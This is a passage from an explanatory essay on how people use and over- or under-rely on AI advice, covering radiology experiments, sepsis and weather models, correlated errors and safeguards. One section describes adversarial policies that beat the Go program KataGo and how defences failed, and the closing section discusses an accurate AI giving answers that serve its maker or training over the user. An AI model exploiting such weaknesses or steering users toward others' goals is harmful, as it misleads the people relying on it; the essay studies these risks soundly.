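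The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output. They gave their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: a white or hazy area in the lungs, and an abnormality of the heart or central chest.

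The most informative comparison is between the same radiologist's views of the same patient with and without AI, but the radiologist may remember the first reading. The researchers therefore used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. This order prevents memory of the AI's prediction from affecting the reading without AI, but it mixes the AI's effect with that of a second look.

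Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists saw each X-ray and history, and a finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave averaged above 50 percent. One limitation is that if the AI detected a disease the specialists missed, it would be scored as wrong. But the main results were similar under several other standards, including one that kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

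When Agarwal and colleagues compared a patient who had a finding with one who did not, the AI gave the first patient the higher probability 85 percent of the time, outperforming 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have scored 88 percent. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions moved their probabilities about 18 percent closer to those predictions but did not improve their average performance. The clinical history did help, bringing their probabilities 4 percent closer to the panel's answers.

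Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. Those who had been unsure themselves also improved, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent got worse. Someone who understood the AI's predictions and reasoned correctly would not, on average, do worse in any of these groups, so the radiologists must have been misusing the predictions.

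### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log(posterior odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds).

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds of the finding before seeing the prediction. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, which gives Bayes' rule. The paper defines automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, where the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too much weight relative to their own, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*.

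The estimates use data from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI. The estimates depend on how much the radiologists assumed the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, so the researchers compared three versions of the model.

| Assumed treatment of the AI's prediction | *b* | *d* | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of the radiologist's own evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
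| As overlapping with it, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| As overlapping with it, all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

All three versions show neglect. In the version that fits best, radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it is based on the same X-ray they examined. Agarwal and colleagues call this second mistake signal dependence neglect.

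The weights act as exponents. With a *b* of 0.26, a prediction that is 13 times as likely with the finding as without it has the effect of one that is about twice as likely (13 to the power 0.26 is 1.95). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20 percent and then sees a prediction of that strength, which is independent evidence. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 76 percent, but with the best-fitting weights it would rise to about 37 percent.

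Underweighting alone cannot make AI advice harmful. If this radiologist gave their own evidence its full weight (*d* = 1) and only underweighted the AI's, their estimate would rise from 20 percent to 33 percent. A radiologist who orders follow-up above 50 percent would still not order it, and would get no benefit from the AI. One who orders it above 30 percent would now order it, but so would an ideal reasoner, whose estimate would rise from 20 percent to 76 percent and pass any cut-off between 20 and 33. Underweighted advice therefore changes a decision only when the decision should change, although some of the changed decisions will still turn out badly by chance.

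Overweighting the AI's prediction can lead to a wrong decision. If the prediction is three times as likely with the finding as without it, a radiologist who initially put the chance of the finding at 20 percent should raise it to 43 percent. One who gives the prediction twice its proper weight (a *b* of 2) would raise it to 69 percent and wrongly order follow-up, because 43 percent is below the 50 percent cut-off.

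Counting the same evidence twice can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a faint patch on an X-ray and estimates a 45 percent chance of the finding. The AI gives a calibrated prediction of 30 percent, which already accounts for the patch and everything else the radiologist saw. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate to 30 percent. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will take it as further support for the finding. Giving the prediction full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate from 45 percent to 76. With the best-fitting weights, the estimate rises to 54 percent, still enough to cross a 50 percent cut-off.

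In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the harm from double counting. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap could therefore make their decisions worse.

The data show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it raised their probabilities on average, but an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the assessments by the effect that double counting should have. In the 25 percent where it should move radiologists in the right direction without going too far, seeing the AI's prediction brought them 0.095 closer to the panel on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 22.5 percent where it should move them in the wrong direction, they ended up 0.042 further away. In the rest, where it should move them in the right direction but possibly too far, they ended up 0.032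 further away.

The team did not register this modelling in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the result that AI failed to help on average. But the model explains radiologists' behaviour better than one alternative, that fear of being sued makes them willing to add a finding but not to rule one out. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates of its probability and became more accurate.

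### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, a hospital may do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists were more accurate with its prediction than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and they did better without its prediction. A radiologist working with the AI was therefore the best choice in few cases. Radiologists also took about 4 percent longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

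The best division also depends on how the harm of a missed finding compares with the value of the radiologist's time, which the researchers set at $10 per patient. For white or hazy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if avoiding a miss is worth less than $100. As that value rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. An ideal reasoner would always benefit from seeing it, but even at $10,000 per miss, the AI should decide 21 percent of cases alone because the ideal reasoner would never overrule it on them.

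These proportions apply to an AI from 2019. A much better system would probably decide more cases alone, and radiologists would lose more by giving it so little weight. The analysis also considers one finding at a time. A hospital saves little by leaving one finding to the AI if a radiologist still has to examine the same X-ray for a dozen others.

Another possibility is to show predictions only to the radiologists who use them well. About 48 percent of the participants did better with AI on the two main findings. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for what distinguished them, using the same experiment but all 15 findings with AI predictions. Average accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, but among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained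 more. Someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to accept advice. However, the differences were around half a percentage point, and the link with confidence was weaker under some other measures.

The same approach to dividing cases has worked outside medicine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes the fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the right answer.

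| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people alone on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people who see its prediction on the rest | 74.9% |

People and AI were both useful, but mostly on different statements. Once the AI had decided the cases on which it was confident, showing people its predictions for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The best statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's predictions reached 75.3 percent, so more elaborate teamwork could have added little.

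These fact-checkers also followed the AI too little, but for a different reason. They gave the AI nearly the right weight but were far too sure of themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fitted the same kind of model and estimated a weight of 0.8 on the AI's evidence and 1.6 on people's own, so a person whose own evidence justified odds of four to one would act as if the odds were about nine to one. The fact-checkers were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false. In the model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

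Both groups show automation neglect as defined above, because *b* is below *d* in each. But the fact-checkers mainly needed to learn how often they were wrong, while the radiologists needed to learn how informative the AI's predictions were and how much those predictions overlapped with their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs may do the reverse. This is still a guess, because there is only one experiment on each group, and the two used different tasks and AI systems.

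### Five years of AI in a working hospital

In most experiments, people use an AI that is new to them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists at a large academic health system, which began introducing an AI for pulmonary embolism in 2019. These blood clots in the arteries of the lungs kill more than 30 percent of untreated patients. When the AI detected one, it displayed an orange alert and marked the suspicious area of the scan.

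Radiologists agreed with 97 percent of the AI's negative answers and 84 percent of its positive ones. Some gap is reasonable because they diagnosed an embolism in only about 10 percent of scans. The high agreement also doesn't show that radiologists deferred to the AI, since two good readers will usually agree anyway.

Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open, and add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The vendor also improved the software's interface during these years.

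The right rejection rate depends on how many of the AI's alerts were false, which nobody measured independently. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 scans show an embolism. One hypothetical system catches 880 of them and wrongly flags 180 other scans, while another catches 970 and wrongly flags 90. Each gives 1,060 alerts, close to the rate in the hospital. A perfect checker would reject 17 percent of the first system's alerts but only 8.5 percent of the second's, so the radiologists' 12 percent rejection rate would be too low for the first system and too high for the second. Whether radiologists had become too trusting therefore cannot be judged from their rejection rate.

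The hospital's other figures don't settle the question either. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism on 10.1 percent of scans before the hospital had the AI and 10.3 percent afterwards, and mortality was roughly unchanged. The fall in rejections would by itself add only about two diagnoses per hundred scans, which would be hard to detect because the monthly rate ranged from 7 to 14 percent. Even a visible rise would not show whether the added diagnoses were correct.

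Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. Among those whose first alert the radiologist had rejected, the AI and the radiologist agreed that the second scan showed no embolism in 65 percent of cases and an embolism in 31 percent. This supports the rejections only weakly, because very few patients had a second scan, doctors presumably chose those who still worried them, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

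A panel of specialists could provide better evidence by rereading a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. Radiologists accepted about 180 more alerts per thousand in the second year than in the first. If 150 of those were real embolisms, the change prevented many more mistakes than it caused. If only 50 were real, it mostly added unnecessary treatment with blood thinners, although missing an embolism is dangerous enough that some extra false alarms might be worth accepting.

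Such a panel could show whether decisions had improved, but not whether radiologists were still looking carefully. If the AI was good enough, they might have stopped examining flagged scans and still become more accurate. To find out, the hospital could hide the AI's answer on a small random share of scans each year and have someone else promptly check those scans. If radiologists' unaided readings got worse, their attention or skill had probably declined.

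Radiologists' responses to the AI changed in different ways, which makes a general shift toward deference less likely. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20 percent of positive findings to rejecting none. But among those most inclined to reject them, the rejection rate fell from about 65 percent to 30 percent, then rose to about 50 percent by the fifth year. Agreement with the AI was also a poor guide to how closely radiologists looked at its evidence. Those who moved the cursor over 8 percent of alerts and those who moved it over 45 percent both accepted about 81 percent of positive findings, while those who moved it over 26 percent accepted 91 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group may have bypassed the AI, while the group that looked most often was finding reasons to reject its answers.

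### How other trials can find over-reliance

Counts of overturned correct judgments, such as the one in *Stuck on Suggestions*, do not measure how much weight people give an AI. This is one reason some trials can find doctors giving up correct answers because an AI was wrong, even if radiologists give AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserves. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 45 percent, correctly leaning towards "absent", and the AI provides independent but misleading evidence of 13 to 1 that it is present. With the weights from the radiology experiment, the radiologist moves to 62 percent and changes the answer. That counts as automation bias, although an ideal reasoner would have moved to 91 percent. Counts of overturned judgments can therefore be high among people who underuse an AI, especially when their own evidence is weak.

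In trials that plant errors in the AI's advice, participants receive a much less accurate AI than the one advertised. They may therefore give its advice too much weight, even if the same weight would be too little for the advertised AI.

A single average weight can also hide opposite mistakes by the same person. In the face-judging experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people estimated the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76 percent of the time and the participants 61 percent. In the model used for the radiologists, the estimated weight on the AI's evidence (0.51) was again lower than the weight on people's own (0.78). But the model fitted the averages poorly, because people barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a confident belief and changed them most when it contradicted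 one.

A simpler rule did much better. People kept their estimate if the AI agreed with it, and otherwise moved a little over halfway towards 50 percent. Under this rule, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a person is over 21 moves to about 32 percent when the AI answers "over 21". If the AI's answer is independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives only 23 percent. Someone who starts at 45 percent moves to 48, when they should move to 69. So the rule gives the AI too much weight when it contradicts a confident belief and too little when the person is unsure. (The first of these may be less of a mistake than it looks, since people who say 10 percent are often too confident and have reason to move further.)

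The radiologists may have done something similar, since AI made them less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. But the face-judging rule may not carry over to experts, because Agarwal and colleagues found that a more flexible model gave nearly the same decision cut-offs as their own.

People can also look less carefully and still follow an AI too little. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as most uncertain. Yet when the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply accepted its answer. The same people would therefore appear to show either automation bias or neglect of the AI, depending on whether an observer watched them search or compared their answers with the AI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength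 of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

The radiology experiment is the best evidence on experts who have examined a case themselves, and it suggests that they give accurate AI too little weight on average. They also moved toward some predictions that should have moved them the other way. But participants had to consider each finding and enter a probability, and they knew that researchers were studying them. The experiment cannot show how often a radiologist at the end of a night shift signs a report after only a glance at the AI's answer.

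## When average accuracy misleads

Even if radiologists give an accurate AI too little weight, giving it more may not always help. An AI's accuracy is an average over past cases and can be a poor guide to the next one. A few of the AI's errors may do far more harm than the rest. The new cases may also differ from the old ones, or someone may be choosing them to make the AI fail.

### A few very harmful errors

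Suppose a hospital can have either an AI or a pharmacist set drug doses. The pharmacist gets 5 percent of doses slightly wrong, and each error does 1 unit of harm. The AI gets only 1 percent wrong, but one in twenty of its errors is a tenfold overdose, which does 1,000 units of harm. The rest do 1 unit each. Over 10,000 doses, the pharmacist makes 500 errors and does 500 units of harm. The AI makes 100 errors, but five of them are overdoses, so it does 5,095 units of harm, about ten times as much as the less accurate pharmacist.

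Reporting misses and false alarms separately would not reveal this problem, because a slightly high dose and a tenfold overdose would count as the same kind of error. A trial might not reveal it either. The AI gives a tenfold overdose about once in 2,000 doses, so a trial of 1,000 doses has a 61 percent chance of including none. In that case, the hospital would see about ten small errors from the AI and 50 from the pharmacist.

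Surgeons have the same difficulty with complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula, often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95 percent limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, when the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

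A thousand doses without an overdose therefore rule out only overdose rates above about 1 in 333. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such doses. In this example, the AI does less harm than the pharmacist only if it causes an overdose in fewer than about 1 in 25,000 doses, so the hospital would need about 75,000 doses without an overdose to be confident that the AI is less harmful.

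The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit on the overdose rate and a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. After 1,000 doses without an overdose, a hospital that treated 3/*n* as the AI's actual overdose rate would expect 30 overdoses in the next 10,000 and reject the AI. By that reasoning, it would also have to dismiss a new pharmacist with the same record.

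### When the record no longer applies

The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the cases an AI is used on differ from those it was tested on.

Epic Systems, a medical software company, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. In Epic's own tests, the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not in 76 to 83 percent of comparisons. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 63 percent for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis there, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged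 had sepsis.

Epic and the University of Michigan team also measured accuracy differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A doctor who wanted early warning therefore could not rely on Epic's figure, because it partly measured something else.

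Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It outperformed the original in all four, scoring a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 82 to 92 percent of the time. But performance varied considerably between sites, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's cut-off, it would have missed more cases.

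How researchers calculate an average also matters. The sepsis model updates its score throughout a patient's stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new version ranked patients correctly 86 percent of the time when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 62 percent when they counted every score. A doctor sees the scores as they arrive and cannot know which will be the highest, so the lower figure better describes the evidence behind a single decision.

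An average can also hide a group of patients on whom the AI does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid tumours and fainter, partly solid ones. Suppose an AI is right about 95 percent of the solid tumours and 75 percent of the faint ones. If nine in ten tumours in the test are solid, its overall accuracy is 93 percent. At a clinic where half are faint, the same rates give an accuracy of 85 percent. Hospitals cannot always check for this because their records may not include the feature that separates the groups, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out.

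Weather forecasting provided a more direct test, because record-breaking weather is by definition more extreme than anything in the earlier data for that place. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a leading European forecast based on the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models were mostly better over the whole of 2020, but when the weather broke a local record for heat, cold or wind, the physics-based forecast was better at almost every lead time. The AI models underestimated temperatures during record heat, and the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

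Two papers from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that AI cannot forecast unprecedented weather. Developers had trained these AI models to give a single forecast with the smallest squared error, which means predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 41 degrees, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42. The correct average is 40, so this kind of forecast will miss the record whenever it falls. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average looks too low if researchers select only the days that turned out extreme. (Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and got a consistent result when they instead selected cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record.)

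Newer AI systems forecast a range of outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared two of them with the European centre's set of physics-based forecasts. Of the heat records in 2022, 39 to 45 percent were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI systems. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based share to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI systems still scored better on extremes overall. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI kept its advantage for heat records broken by wide margins, but that its advantage for wind shrank as the margins grew and the forecasts looked further ahead. So an AI system can keep its advantage on events outside its past data, but people need to test whether it does.

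*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that if an observer knows nothing about how conditions have changed, an AI's past behaviour does not rule out any decision it might make. Old records often remain useful because observers usually know something about the change, such as that a hospital has bought a new scanner but treats the same patients.

A checker's record of successful overrides can also go out of date. Byun and Wilder fitted rules for combining human and AI forecasts on some topics, then tested them on a topic they had left out. The rules worked well on some new topics, but the relationship between human and AI forecasts sometimes changed in ways that would have been hard to predict.

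### When someone chooses the cases

An AI's average accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on cases that an opponent has chosen. Suppose a bank's AI wrongly approves one fraudulent payment in 10,000. A thief who finds out what those payments have in common can send only payments of that kind, and the AI will approve nearly all of them. The bank could have tested the AI on 30,000 ordinary payments without learning how often it would fail against this thief.

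Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained another program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by leading KataGo into a blunder that loses a large ring of stones. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

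Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. The program then never lost to the original attacker, but an adapted attacker won 92 percent of games. Another won 56 percent against a later version that searched much further ahead.
- The researchers trained KataGo against a series of new attackers over nine rounds. The result could beat the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42 percent of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. A newly trained attacker won 81 percent at a shallower setting and only 4 percent at a deeper one.
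- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. An adapted attacker beat it in 78 percent of games.

These defences stopped known attacks and made new ones harder to find, but did not remove the weakness. Humans find the positions easy, so an amateur watching KataGo could correctly override a program that is far better at Go. But the amateur would first have to know that rings of stones are a problem for KataGo, and people learned this only by using a program built to search for weaknesses.

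### Errors that everyone shares

When many people defer to the same system, they make the same mistakes. Suppose every doctor in a town misdiagnoses 20 percent of rashes and an AI misdiagnoses 10 percent. If a patient sees three doctors whose errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.8 percent of the time. If all three defer to the AI, they will all be wrong 10 percent of the time. Deferring makes each doctor more accurate, but a second opinion no longer helps the patient catch a mistake. A patient who follows the majority would do about equally well either way, since a majority of the independent doctors is right 89.6 percent of the time and the AI is right 90 percent of the time. But independent doctors often disagree when one of them is wrong, which gives the patient a reason to ask for a test.

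*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a more general result from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its users' failures coincide.

Using different AI systems helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero under different assumptions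 about how often independent models would agree. For example, if a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models may choose it.

Copies of the same model add very little. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

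Shared errors do not change the average number of errors, but whether they coincide matters a great deal if people can deal with only a few problems at once. The timing makes no difference if a hundred mistakes on one day do the same total harm as one mistake on each of a hundred days.

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this limit in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car asks for confirmation before it proceeds. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars asked at once that some waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Waymo paused the service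 and said it would give the cars more information about outages so they could act more decisively, a remedy that relies partly on the cars asking for less checking.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of deference can accept all of this and ask whether people do any better in rare cases. The dosing example assumes that the pharmacist never gives a tenfold overdose. If one in a hundred of the pharmacist's errors were a tenfold overdose, the pharmacist would also give five such overdoses in 10,000 doses, and the total harm would be 5,495 units, slightly more than the AI's. A hospital that had checked 1,000 of the pharmacist's doses probably would not have seen an overdose. The example shows that accuracy alone does not justify deferring to the AI, but we cannot assume that people are safer when nobody has measured their worst errors.

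People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), distorting images significantly changed how well people recognised them in 58 of 65 conditions, although people still did better than chance in 54. When forecasting record heat, the uncorrected physics-based system missed more records than the AI systems that critics had expected to fail.

Defenders can add that a checker prevents rare disasters only by recognising them. Suppose the pharmacist reviews the AI's doses, catches four of the five overdoses and rarely changes a correct dose. The harm falls from 5,095 units to about 1,100, which is still more than twice the harm the original pharmacist would do alone. The review would have to catch more than about 92 percent of the overdoses to bring the harm below the pharmacist's own level.

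Checkers can recognise some failures that are visible in a single case, if they know what to look for, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg. The doctor can reject a photograph of a sleeve, and a Go player who knows about the rings can see the danger. People seem much worse at noticing that a system has become less reliable, as in the heart-sound trial, because this shows up only over many cases. One trial is limited evidence, but it gives little reason to expect that telling checkers to be vigilant will protect against distribution shift.

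Overriding an alert because nothing looks wrong yet can also be a mistake. Wong and colleagues report that when the new sepsis model correctly predicted sepsis, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of recognising it, depending on the hospital. However, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, so a doctor would need to examine the patient or order a test before starting treatment.

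### Safeguards aimed at rare errors

One safeguard that does not depend on a checker noticing every failure is abstention, in which the AI passes uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the hospital's dosing AI hands the pharmacist the 500 doses in 10,000 that it is least certain about, and these include four of the five overdoses. If the pharmacist sets those doses from scratch, the total harm is again about 1,100 units, but the pharmacist handles 500 doses instead of reviewing 10,000. Abstention fails if the AI is confident when it makes its worst errors. It can also fail when too many cases become uncertain at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

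An AI's measure of uncertainty can become unreliable when conditions change. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person and an AI together produce a set of possible answers that should include the right one a chosen percentage of the time. When the researchers changed the conditions, a method that kept adjusting stayed close to that percentage, while a fixed method drifted away and did not recover. Adjusting requires finding out the right answers, which a doctor who never sees the patient again may not do.

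Software can also look for distribution shift directly by flagging inputs that differ from the training data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this software catches obvious outliers but has trouble detecting subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images, even when those changes make the AI less accurate. It might therefore reject the photograph of a sleeve but miss the effect of a new X-ray machine.

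A hospital can also check a random sample of answers each month. Suppose an AI normally gets 1 percent of answers wrong. If the hospital checks 200 answers and investigates when it finds six or more errors, it would investigate needlessly about one month in 60. If the error rate rose to 5 percent, the hospital would have a more than 90 percent chance of noticing within a month. But this sample is far too small to detect overdoses that occur once in 2,000 doses.

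Another safeguard is to compare the AI's answers with those of a second system. If each is wrong on 1 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 2 percent of questions, which include 99 percent of the first system's errors. But if the second system is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, the comparison reveals only half of those errors. Having a second AI grade the first can fail for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that language models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models they graded, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

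A second system therefore needs to work differently enough to make different mistakes. Another Go program would be a poor check on KataGo, since Tseng and colleagues report that the same kind of attack works on several programs built by separate teams. A physics-based weather forecast might be a better check on an AI forecast than a second AI trained on the same data, because Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to make errors on the same events.

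The second system can also be much simpler than the AI. The hospital's software could hold any dose more than three times the usual amount for the patient's weight until a pharmacist had calculated it independently. If the correct doses were close to the usual ones, this would stop all five overdoses and reduce the AI's harm to about 95 units, less than a fifth of the pharmacist's. It would not stop a normal dose of a drug the patient is allergic to, so the hospital would need a separate check for that.

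## When an accurate AI serves other goals

The hospital's overdoses and KataGo's blunders happened because a system failed to find the right answer. A system that can find the right answer may still give the user a different one, because its maker profits from that or because its training rewarded something else. Accuracy tests mostly measure whether a system can find the answer, but a user who defers to it also needs it to answer in the user's interest.

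### A well-informed adviser who wants a higher dose

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but has a different goal. In the standard example, put here in terms of a painkiller, the best dose for a patient, *θ*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A doctor who gives a dose *a* has a loss of (*a* − *θ*)². The adviser knows *θ* exactly but would like every patient to get slightly more, so the adviser's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². The difference between their goals, *b*, is 0.05, and both know it.

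A doctor who decides alone can do no better than give everyone 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083.

The doctor could instead ask the adviser for *θ*. But if the doctor believed the reported number, the adviser would add 0.05 to it. A doctor who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the adviser would then add more, so the adviser can't credibly report an exact number. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser will in effect report only which of several intervals *θ* lies in. Here there are at most three: "low" (0 to 0.13), "medium" (0.13 to 0.47) and "high" (0.47 to 1). The doctor responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

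The adviser now has no reason to lie. For a patient on the border between low and medium, the adviser would like a dose of 0.18, which is exactly halfway between 0.07 and 0.30. For anyone below the border, "medium" would lead to a dose too high even for the adviser. If *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, the doctor's average loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

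With *b* at 0.05, *N* is 3 and the loss is 0.016. (Vaguer arrangements are possible too, but Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns *θ*, both sides prefer the one with the most intervals.)

The remaining option is to let the adviser choose the dose. Every patient then gets 0.05 too much, and the doctor's loss is *b*², or 0.0025. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compared this option with asking for advice and found that delegation is better as long as the conflict between the two goals is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. The table gives the doctor's average loss for several values of *b*.

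| Divergence *b* | Decide alone | Use the adviser's report | Let the adviser decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

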